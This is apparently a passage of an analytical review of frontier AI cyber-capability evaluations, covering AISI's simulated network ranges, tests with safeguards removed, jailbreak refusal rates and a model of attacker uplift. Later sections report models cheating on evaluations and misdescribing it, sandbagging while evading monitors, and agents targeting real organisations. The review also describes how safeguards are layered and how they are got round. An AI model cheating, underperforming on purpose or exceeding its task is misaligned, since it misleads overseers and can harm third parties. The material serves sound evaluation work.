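The NCSC's March article estimated that The Last Ones would take a person 14 hours, according to teiss, while AISI estimated 20 hours in April and repeated that figure in its later comparison of open models. AISI's April post doesn't explain the difference. Both figures are rough estimates, not timings of people who completed the range, and AISI warns that its expert estimates for shorter cyber tasks could be too high or too low.

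It is safest to assume that a skilled person would need 14 to 20 hours, or about two to three working days. The 20-hour estimate is the more recent. The uncertainty would matter if AISI used the simulated network to calculate how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete is growing, but it had too few such networks to do so. The uncertainty doesn't affect the number of completed runs and steps.

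The same NCSC article gives a figure of 22 steps for Opus 4.6, which happens to match Mythos Preview's April average. AISI's average for Opus 4.6 was 16, so the 22 was probably its best run. Comparing that run with Mythos Preview's average would wrongly suggest that the two models performed equally well.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's other range of that period, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range before its ability to attack them was tested.

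The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May, the first time any model had done so. The interval is again about 7% to 65%. In those three attempts, the model crossed from office computers to the industrial side of a simulated plant and finished the attack there. But AISI describes both ranges as small, undefended networks to which the attacker already has access. Cooling Tower did not test the model against a plant whose operators watch the equipment and can switch to manual control.

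### What the missing defenders change

AISI's April 2026 ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalties for triggering alerts, and each of these absences makes the model's task easier.

Without defensive tooling, no software blocks malicious programs or records what they do, so the agent can bring in and run any tools.

Without a penalty for alerts, the agent has no reason to be discreet. It can scan every machine and try one approach after another. A run that would have triggered a thousand alerts counts the same in the score as one that would have triggered none. The behaviour in the logs is also a poor guide to how the same model would act if instructed to avoid detection. The model might do better against defenders than its noisy runs suggest, or it might become so cautious that it makes no progress.

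Without active defenders, nobody changes a stolen password, disconnects a compromised machine or closes the route the agent used to get in. The agent can pursue a wrong idea for hours, using up only tokens.

Ghanem said in 2025 that the ability to avoid a monitoring system was probably the first thing he would want to check when assessing these risks. He also wanted AISI's ranges to include realistic defensive tools. Building such a range takes people who know how to defend a large network, and he noted that they are mostly busy defending real ones. This helps explain why AISI's first ranges lacked defensive tools even though its own staff considered them important.

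In April, AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it promised harder ranges. AISI's statement left open whether the model could get through a hardened network, and whether it could do so while people or tools respond to the attack. The range that AISI reported on in December bears mainly on the first question.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route through it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. According to a summary quoted in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque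 más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC helped review the design and found no complete route to the goal.

The network runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, computers and permissions. Its accounts are divided into three "forests", one each for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. An administrator in one forest has no automatic rights in another, so an intruder who takes over the corporate forest still has to find a way into research.

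Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, which quotes AISI's technical report, lists further protections:

- single sign-on, which lets the company control logins centrally;
- a dedicated workstation for administrators, which keeps their powerful accounts away from everyday machines;
- signed or encrypted internal traffic, which makes messages between machines hard to forge or read;
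- endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that detects and blocks malicious activity.

The agent started on a Kali Linux machine with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI gave it only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research domain by obtaining the built-in administrator account's password hash (a scrambled form of the password).

The Last Ones contained a route that its designers had planted for the agent to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, so the agent had to find a weakness that the designers had overlooked or thought they had closed. This is closer to what an attacker faces in a well-run company. Zero Energy also had no planned list of steps on which to award partial credit, and the published results record only whether a run reached the goal.

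In the results below, the counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the medians come from Help Net Security.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run took about three times as long as the five hours given in headlines.

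AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that it "was solved the first time we used it". AISI's experts had just spent five months on the network and had been measuring these models for three years, but they were badly wrong about how long it would go unsolved. That should lower confidence in any forecast that a particular defence will hold for a year.

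GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so the 95% interval for its success rate is about 74% to 100%. This is much more informative than a result of 3 in 10, even though the number of runs is almost the same. But the interval applies only to repeated attacks on this one network, which the model breaks into reliably. The runs can't establish what share of other hardened networks it would break into, because they are a sample of only one network.

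#### What separated Astra from Sol

AISI's technical report attributes the success to behaviour that resembled research. In the passage quoted by Help Net Security, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography, network protocols and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because those ranges had planted routes, which gave agents less need to invent new ones.

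The difference between Sol and the two Astra models is much larger here than on exploit tests. Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI and Penligent, but on Zero Energy Sol solved nothing and Astra solved everything. Wang and colleagues also found that restoring a target's defences widened the gaps between models. A pass/fail score exaggerates such gaps, though, because a Sol run that failed at the last obstacle would count the same as one that never got started. Two failures would also be much weaker evidence than twelve, and neither Mathur nor Help Net Security reports how many times Sol tried.

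### How the conditions of Zero Energy affected the result

The most awkward caveat is that the agents started with more network access than AISI intended. AISI meant them to begin outside the network and compromise the company's external machines first, but a misconfigured router let them pass off their connections as internal ones. They could then reach protected services and the servers that control the Windows domains. Mathur quotes AISI's conclusion that the models "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login credentials.

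The error removed an entire stage of the attack. Zero Energy therefore tests what the Astra models can do from inside a network, as The Last Ones did. It doesn't show that they can break into a hardened company from outside. The error doesn't explain the rest of the result, because the agents still had to get from inside the network to the administrator's password hash, and AISI had left them no route for that either. The comparison with Sol also seems to hold. Sol likely attacked the same network, in which case it had the same advantage and still failed.

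Real networks are full of misconfigured routers, and an attacker who finds one isn't cheating, so the error makes the result more relevant to ordinary companies. But it makes Zero Energy less useful as a test of hardening, since a hardened target is by definition well configured. It also weakens the evidence that the network had no way in. The design review had found no complete route, but AISI's own checks missed a mistake that opened a large part of the network.

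AISI had disabled virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that keeps sensitive data in a part of memory that even the operating system can't read, and Credential Guard, which uses that feature to protect stored login secrets. According to Help Net Security, these features didn't work well on the test's virtual machines. Using virtual machines makes a range affordable, but here it got in the way of a protection that a physical office computer could run. This omission could matter a great deal, because the goal of the test was to obtain a login secret. Without a run in which Credential Guard was on, we can't tell whether it would have stopped the models, slowed them down or made no difference.

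The systems also lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI, so the network was at least two months behind on patches. Many companies are too, so this is one of the more realistic ways the test reduced security. Its effect on the results depends on whether the agents used any flaw that the missing patches would have fixed.

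AISI disabled the models' safeguards as well, a condition that affects the pool of possible attackers more than it affects the network.

Other features of the test probably made it harder. The agents had no human guidance and no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download new tools. AISI noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or human steering could all improve the results. The network also had no forgotten old servers or users to trick, both of which give attackers openings, and no cloud services, which add both openings and protections. According to Infosecurity Magazine, NCSC deputy technology chief Peter Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

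AISI called its findings a conservative estimate of the models' capabilities, to "be read as a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for elicitation, because a more determined tester could have got more out of the same models. But the findings should not be read as a minimum for how well the models would do against real companies. The router error and the absence of defenders made the attack easier, and the missing Credential Guard may have too. AISI has not measured the effect of any of these.

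### Which of April's doubts remain

Zero Energy largely resolves the doubt about hardening. In April, models had completed only ranges with weak protections and a planted route. By December, two had repeatedly compromised a network with separate forests, protected administrator accounts and automated endpoint protection. A company can no longer assume that these measures will stop an unaided model that has already reached its internal network.

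The effect of hardening is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues could run the same exploit tasks with defences off and on, and count the exploits that still worked. The two AISI networks don't allow this comparison because they differ in layout, goal and whether the designers planted a route, as well as in their protections. The models tested also differ, and AISI's December results cover only OpenAI models, so Mythos Preview, which scored 3 of 10 on The Last Ones, has no score on Zero Energy. Sol's failure suggests that the stronger network stops some capable models, but measuring the effect of hardening properly would require running one model against one network with each protection switched off and on in turn.

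Zero Energy does little to resolve the doubt about defenders. It improves on the earlier ranges by including endpoint protection, a defensive tool, but its network had no security operations centre (the team that monitors and responds to alerts) and no AI system doing that job. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team of this kind. In the same post, the NCSC advised organisations to watch for intruders continuously, among other measures.

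The Zero Energy run times give a rough idea of how long a response team would have to notice and stop an attack. A typical GPT-6 Astra run lasted nearly two days, and even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest lasted over five hours. A team that noticed the intruder in the first hour would have had time to act, but one that returned on Monday to an alert from Friday night would have been too late against either model. Diario TI reported a similar point from Haigh, that such attacks would be detectable but that this helps only if defenders react in time. The agents in these runs had nobody to hide from, however. Hiding might slow them down, while a larger budget or several agents working in parallel might speed them up.

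### Tests with an active defender

*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by the security company Alias Robotics, reports some figures for attacks against a defender that responds. An automated AI defender closed ports and changed the network's rules during the attack. Attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, and the defender prevented every attack in several configurations that the company calls military-grade.

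This supports the view that leaving out defenders raises scores considerably. The numbers deserve caution because they come from a company promoting its own software and approach to defence. The range is also very wide. At the top, attackers still succeeded more than half the time against a defender that reacted at machine speed, so an active defender doesn't guarantee that attacks will fail. A defender in a simulation can also close ports freely, whereas one in a working company might cut off staff or customers by doing so. A useful test would count that damage as well as the attacks the defender stopped.

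Another approach is to test evasion separately from the rest of the attack. Irregular includes it as one of three domains in its suite of short challenges. These challenges can show whether a model knows how to avoid a particular detection tool, but not whether it would stay hidden through a 15-hour intrusion, where one careless action might give it away.

AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges, but none of its post titles through late October mentioned a range with a live response team. Mathur says the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and starting positions both outside and inside the network. Those changes would correct the router error and show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in. Unless the new version also has defenders who respond, it would not show whether the models could finish before someone stopped them.

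## Testing models with their own safeguards removed

AISI disabled the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, and Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym's main tests without the developers' filters. Tests like these measure what a model can do. A model's accessible capability is what a given user can get it to do, which also depends on the filters around the model, the user's type of access, and how hard the user tries to get past those filters and access limits. People often use a single score to measure both what a model can do and its accessible capability.

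OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how widely results can differ depending on the type of access. OpenAI measured how often two of its models completed cyber requests with standard access and with Daybreak Blue, its trusted access programme.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
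| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming (authorised test attacks) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is much better than Sol at writing exploits, but with standard access it completed no more of the exploit requests than Sol did, and perhaps fewer. OpenAI uses these tasks to check that its safeguards leave room for defensive work, so the low percentages measure what people can get by asking openly, not what they could get by deceiving the filters.

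### What the safeguards are and which ones testers remove

Astra's safeguards work at several points. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. In higher-risk uses, classifiers also check the model's internal activity as it writes for signs that harmful content is coming. If they find any, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. Another monitor scans the conversation in two stages. A fast classifier flags cyber and biological topics, then a slower model reasons about the flagged content and blocks answers that break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts whose behaviour looks dangerous.

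Testers with special access usually remove only the classifiers and monitors, so the model's trained refusals remain. Testers can avoid those refusals only if the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse. OpenAI used such versions for some of its biology tests.

Wang and colleagues counted 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by the Chinese model GLM-5.1 as failures in ExploitGym. This probably made little difference to GPT-5.4's score. It exploited 54 of the 898 flaws, and if it had done as well on the 36 tasks it refused as on the rest, it would have exploited about two more. If it could have solved all 36, its score would have been 90. To account for refusals in some biology tests, OpenAI also reports a score that counts every refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper estimate.

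"Safeguards off" means different things in different tests. AISI tests models with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. Daybreak Blue keeps its monitoring and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate OpenAI test of advanced cyber work. A model tested through Daybreak Blue could therefore score lower than the same model with no filters. The remaining safeguards can't have lowered Astra's ExploitBench score, which was 100%, but they could affect results on harder tests.

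### ExploitGym with the filters on

To measure the filters' effect, Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5 and gave it the same kind of plain instructions as before. It made no progress towards an exploit on any task, compared with 120 successes without the filters. In 88.2% of cases, the filters blocked it before it made a tool call, such as running a command or opening a file. The remaining cases averaged 4.4 valid requests to the model, compared with about 375 per task in the main runs, and the model never got past examining the target.

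Wang and colleagues mention no refusals by GPT-5.5 in the runs without filters, so nearly all of its protection on these tasks seems to have come from the filters. Someone who obtained the model without the filters would have had most of its exploit-writing ability.

The result applies to a user who openly asks for an exploit and doesn't try to get past the filters. ExploitGym also gives the model the whole task at once, including a known flaw and a stated goal, which makes the request easy to recognise. OpenAI worries about users who split an attack into harmless-looking steps and spread them over several sessions or accounts. The ExploitGym comparison didn't test whether the filters would catch that. It did show that the filters hinder defenders, because they would have blocked a maintainer checking whether a bug was exploitable just as they would have blocked an attacker.

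### Why test a model that the public can't use

OpenAI thinks any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, which are ways around its safeguards that work for many different requests. While testing Astra, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got it to help develop exploits, and added protections against them. Four private organisations that OpenAI hired to attack the safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

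These results don't show how long an outsider would need. OpenAI's testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which made weaknesses easier to find. One part of their automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, more than most attackers could afford. But attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. A model's score without safeguards helps the developer estimate how much damage a successful jailbreak could do, though it may overstate the damage because a jailbreak can also make the model worse at the task. OpenAI checks for this drop in performance when it rates how serious a jailbreak is.

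An attacker could also steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and run it without filters or an account that OpenAI could ban. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was strengthening the protection and encryption of its more capable models' weights, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Trained refusals would be weak protection after a theft because, according to AISI, people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

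Some of the danger arises inside the companies and institutes that build and test models, where filters designed for customers may be off, even if nobody there intends harm. OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by the model itself as a risk during development as well as after release. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents it was testing without cyber classifiers had targeted real people and organisations. For this risk, a test without filters matches the conditions in which the model is running.

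These are good reasons to run the tests, but they support different uses of the score. A developer preparing for the model to be stolen needs to know what it can do without safeguards. To estimate how much harm customers will cause next month, the developer also needs to know how often the safeguards will fail.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models are another reason to measure capability without safeguards. Anyone can download, run and modify them, so the developer can't enforce filters or withdraw the model later. If an open-weight model soon matches today's best closed model, the closed model's score without safeguards is an early estimate of the capability that will be available to everyone.

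In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It calculated the lag by finding an earlier closed model with similar results and comparing release dates.

One set of tests allowed five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

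AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, its cyber range that simulates a company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at cyber tasks. DeepSeek's lag on this range is therefore longer than seven months, so the headline estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

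AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The models were also cheap to run. At advertised prices, a full-length range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests.

Defenders can reasonably plan for a gap of months before open-weight models match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but the lag estimate is too rough to give a date. Both models are from April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put open-weight equivalents between August and November. However, the lag was measured on open-weight models that matched closed ones from before these two, which were among the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI also warned that its results don't predict whether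 open-weight developers will reproduce those jumps.

### What jailbreak refusal rates add

The argument that a model's score without safeguards doesn't measure public risk depends on how well the safeguards work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals (88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol) don't overlap.

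According to the system card, both figures come from testing the model without the filters that surround it in normal use. Someone attacking the public product would also have to defeat those filters. Sol and Astra can both write many exploits when tested without filters, but Astra's training now makes it harder for an attacker to use that ability, even with no filters in place. The public risk from Astra is therefore smaller than its exploit scores alone would suggest.

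It is hard to say how much smaller, because OpenAI had other AI models write the test prompts specifically to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Astra's 91.5% therefore isn't the share of ordinary harmful requests it refuses. Sol's 59% is also a poor guide to how it responds to normal users, and OpenAI warns against reading it that way.

The choice of prompts may also make Astra look more robust than it is, since an attack that works on an older model can fail on a new one just because the models differ. OpenAI partly guarded against this by taking half the prompts from an attacker model whose prompts it had not used to train Astra. Astra also did better than its predecessors in a separate test in which the attackers adapted their approach over several turns. But a fixed set of prompts can't show how well Astra would resist people who study it for months.

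A model's refusal rate per prompt is also different from its chance of stopping a persistent attacker. If every prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten prompts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and ten variations on a weak approach may all fail. Account bans could also stop the attacker before the tenth attempt. The calculation shows only that repeated attempts could have a substantial chance of success even when the model refuses more than 90% of prompts.

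The refusal test also doesn't establish whether the 8.5% of prompts that got through would have produced anything an attacker could use. In a separate test, OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks against Astra and its safeguards, and none produced an exploit that counted on ExploitBench. Combining jailbreaks with exploit scoring in this way comes closer to measuring accessible capability than either a refusal rate or an exploit score alone.

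### Why removing safeguards doesn't reveal a model's maximum

Even with safeguards removed, a test can underestimate what a model can do. Wang and colleagues gave the models only one two-hour attempt per task and no tools designed specifically for finding or exploiting flaws. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Some of those tasks were surely too hard for them, but Mythos Preview kept making progress in the longer runs, which suggests that others could be solved with more time. In OpenAI's later test against a real browser, Astra's first success took 29 hours.

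Wang and colleagues found that the models together solved 239 tasks, including those solved in the six-hour runs of two Claude models, while the best single model in the main runs solved 157. An attacker with access to several models could try them all, so the best single score understates what is possible even if every model is tested fairly. OpenAI likewise calls its own results a lower bound, because further training, longer runs or better software around the model could reveal more capability.

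Ordinary technical faults can also lower scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reviewed published tests and hundreds of records of agent activity. In some tests, tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failures, and adding a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10%. A scoring bug in one set of tasks made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was. Most of these examples are from outside cybersecurity, so the percentages may not carry over, but exploit tests depend on the same kinds of tools and automatic scoring.

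A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform undetected. OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to behave this way, so it doesn't show that Astra's published scores are artificially low. But it makes a surprisingly low score from a future model harder to trust.

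### How cheating can raise the score

Cheating pushes scores in the other direction. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. A model might search the internet for the solution, attack a system that isn't part of the test, or probe the scoring software for the answer. AISI uses the word without assuming that the model intends to deceive.

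AISI ran five models 475 times each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs with an attempt to cheat:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
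| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another AI model to look for cheating, which may have missed some cases.

A 14.1% cheating rate can raise the model's score by less than 14.1 percentage points, because many attempts to cheat fail and a model that tries to cheat might have solved the task anyway. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has contributed to them. However, it notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do.

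A test by OpenAI gives a clearer idea of how large the distortion could become. It used very hard ExploitGym tasks and a decoy, a weak point in the surrounding system that the model was not supposed to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the decoy in 53% of cases and solved the assigned problem properly in 0.3%. If the decoy had also led to the flag, a tester who checked only the flag would have reported a success rate of over 50% for a model that could properly solve almost none of the tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to lead the model to exploit the decoy, so 53% is not a normal rate. GPT-6 Astra never tried to exploit the decoy.

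Testers can't rely on the model to report what it did. When asked, the models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't help much either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40%. Kirgis and colleagues argue for also checking the commands and their results.

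Whether a shortcut should count depends on what the score is for. A model that finds a published solution hasn't shown that it can write the exploit itself, so its score will be a misleading guide to how it handles new flaws. But real attackers also look up published exploits, so a tester who discards every such run may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model.

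## How a test score bears on real-world uplift

Even a test score free of cheating is only indirect evidence of real-world uplift, which also depends on the target's mitigations and defenders, the model's safeguards, and the attacker's other tools.

### The chain as a product

Writing each step as a probability gives a simple formula for uplift per attempt:

uplift = T × M × D × A × G

- T is the chance that the model succeeds in the test with protections off.
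- M is the share of those successes that still work with the target's mitigations on.
- D is the share of the remaining attacks that finish before defenders stop them.
- A is the chance that the attacker can get the model to do the work despite its safeguards.
- G, the gain, is the share of the resulting successes that the attacker would have missed with the best other tools.

Each term covers only the attacks that got past the earlier steps. The formula therefore holds even when the steps are related, but it can't be filled in with figures from unrelated studies. For example, exploits that survive the mitigations may be unusually hard or easy to detect, so a detection rate measured on other exploits could give the wrong D.

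| Term | Best evidence so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T | Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, defences off | 157 of 898 (17.5%) |
| M | The solved tasks again, defences on | 45 of 157 (29%) |
| D | Tests with automated defenders, none with a human response team | Unknown |
| A | GPT-5.5 asked openly for exploits, filters on | No successes |
| G | A randomised trial with chatbots from 2025 | Mostly not significant |

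For Mythos Preview, T × M is 5%. The other terms can't exceed 1, so 5% is the most an attacker could gain per flaw by leaving the model to work alone for two hours. An attacker who let the model run longer, or who had some skill, could gain more.

A depends on the attacker as much as on the model, and is 1 for an attacker who has stolen the weights and removed the refusals.

G is the hardest term to measure because it requires a baseline. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that comparisons with what attackers can already do are often misleading because analysts rarely share a baseline. For example, in Anthropic's test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could steal $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next best model. But attackers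 had already carried out all 12 exploits in the test, so the $35 million measures skill at past attacks and provides little evidence of uplift.

For expert attackers, the best evidence on G is an anecdote from ExploitBench. Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee had discussed the plan the model used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. The model's exploit is therefore a gain even for a specialist, though the evidence covers only one bug.

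#### Filling the gaps with expert judgement

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use a similar product of probabilities in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They split an attack into steps, such as gaining access and moving through the network, and multiply the chances of success at each step, given success at the one before. Where no measurement exists, they ask experts to estimate the chance from a model's benchmark scores. Seven of their nine attack scenarios showed some uplift from the best AI systems of late 2025.

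The estimates are rough. Nine experts provided figures for one scenario, ransomware against a small company, and a language model playing five experts provided figures for the others. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, and there the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

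Their values for D and A also differ from what a real attacker would face. They assume that the attacker has complete access to the model's dangerous abilities, which sets A to 1. They sometimes also set the chance of evading defences to 100%, reasoning that the other steps already account for it. This avoids counting detection twice, but it provides no separate estimate of what a response team adds.

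Their work does show that total harm also depends on factors a product of this kind leaves out: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, and how much damage a successful attack does. If a model lets a criminal attack ten times as many companies with the same chance of success each time, it provides no uplift per attempt but a great deal in total.

### An attacker with 20 flaws to try

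The number of attempts also changes how much the target's mitigations matter. Suppose an attacker knows of 20 flaws, and Mythos Preview can exploit each with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one exploit works is 1 − (1 − p)^20. With the mitigations off, p is 157/898 and the attacker succeeds about 98% of the time. With the mitigations on, p is 45/898 and the attacker still succeeds about 64% of the time.

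The defences cut the attacker's chance of exploiting a single flaw by 71%. If the attacker can try 20 flaws, the defences cut the chance of getting at least one working exploit by only about a third. Without the defences, the attacker would get an average of 3.5 working exploits from those 20 flaws but needs only one, so most of the exploits that the defences eliminate are ones the attacker didn't need.

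*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists needing only one success as an advantage for attackers and having to penetrate every defence as a disadvantage. Both apply here, because an attacker can use any one of the 20 flaws but must succeed at every step in the product to exploit it.

The defences remain valuable by other measures. The attacker would need about 75 flaws instead of 20 to get back to a 98% chance. An attacker who wants as many working exploits as possible, perhaps to sell them, ends up with 71% fewer.

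A weaker model benefits less from having a choice. With GPT-5.5, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls from 94% to 38% when the defences are turned on. Those 20 attempts would cost about $690, based on Wang and colleagues' estimated average of $34.55 per task with the defences off.

The kind of software matters as well. The next table repeats the calculation for Mythos Preview with 20 flaws of a single kind.

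| 20 flaws in | Defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 99% | 63% |
| V8 | 99% | 85% |
| Linux kernel | 72% | 27% |

An attacker who will accept any victim can pick from all three rows, but one targeting a particular company can use only flaws in software that the company runs and hasn't patched, which may leave two or three candidates. Being able to choose among flaws therefore helps criminals who attack whoever is vulnerable more than it helps a spy with one target.

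#### What the example assumes

The 64% figure assumes that success on one flaw is independent of success on the others. If the same defence protects all 20 flaws, the attacker may succeed on several or on none, depending on whether the model can get past it. In the extreme case, where the attacker succeeds on either all the flaws or none, having 20 is no better than having one, and the chance of success is 5%. Anthropic's Firefox test gives some reason to worry about this, since almost every success there relied on the same two bugs.

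The example also assumes that the attacker already has the flaws and an input that triggers each one, but an attacker who needs a zero-day would have neither.

This example assumes that nobody detects the attacker. That assumption matters little while the attacker is building the exploit, because the victim can't see failures on the attacker's own copy of the software. It matters much more when the attempts have to touch the real target. If, for illustration, each failed attempt gave defenders a one-in-five chance of locking the attacker out for good, the chance of success would fall from 98% to 51% with the mitigations off, and from 64% to 21% with them on. Mitigations force the attacker to make more attempts, and each attempt is another chance to get caught, so mitigations and detection together protect more than either does alone.

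In one respect the example makes the attacker look weaker than a real one, who could try each flaw several times.

### Whether weakened tests warn or mislead

Cheng and colleagues argue that tests run with weakened defences are useful as a warning. In February 2026 the best models could barely build exploits even with most defences turned off, but soon afterwards Mythos Preview built complete exploits against widely used software. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months of May 2026.

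Their argument relies only on the pattern that T rises before T × M does. It requires no estimate of detection, access or gain, so it can give a software maker a reason to start preparing, but it can't be used to estimate how much harm to prepare for.

The evidence for this pattern is limited but encouraging. One developer saw it across two successive models, and ExploitGym's results fit it. The pattern also gave people outside Anthropic only about a month's warning, since the company published its two crude Firefox exploits in March and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The months between a restricted model and its public equivalents are more useful to defenders, who can anticipate them without a weakened test.

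Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) support a version of the early-warning view in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They argue that abilities which appear only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread, so policymakers need to know the best an agent can do as well as its average. Their favourable conditions are large budgets and a person who steps in when the agent gets stuck on something incidental. They prefer realistic, messy tasks to simplified ones, so their argument supports generous elicitation more than it supports switching off a target's defences. They also warn that one success under good conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt will go, and recommend reporting success rates for a given budget.

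Critics hold that the defences and operations that these tests leave out are the hard part of an attack. Lee and Brumley object to tests without V8's sandbox for this reason. Quinn makes a similar argument about networks in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* He notes that AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, and takes the model's failure on the industrial range, Cooling Tower, as a sign that it lacked some of the skills for complex attacks.

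Part of Quinn's criticism is now out of date, because a newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower the next month. But his doubt about defended systems still applies, because none of AISI's ranges, including the hardened one from December, had a response team.

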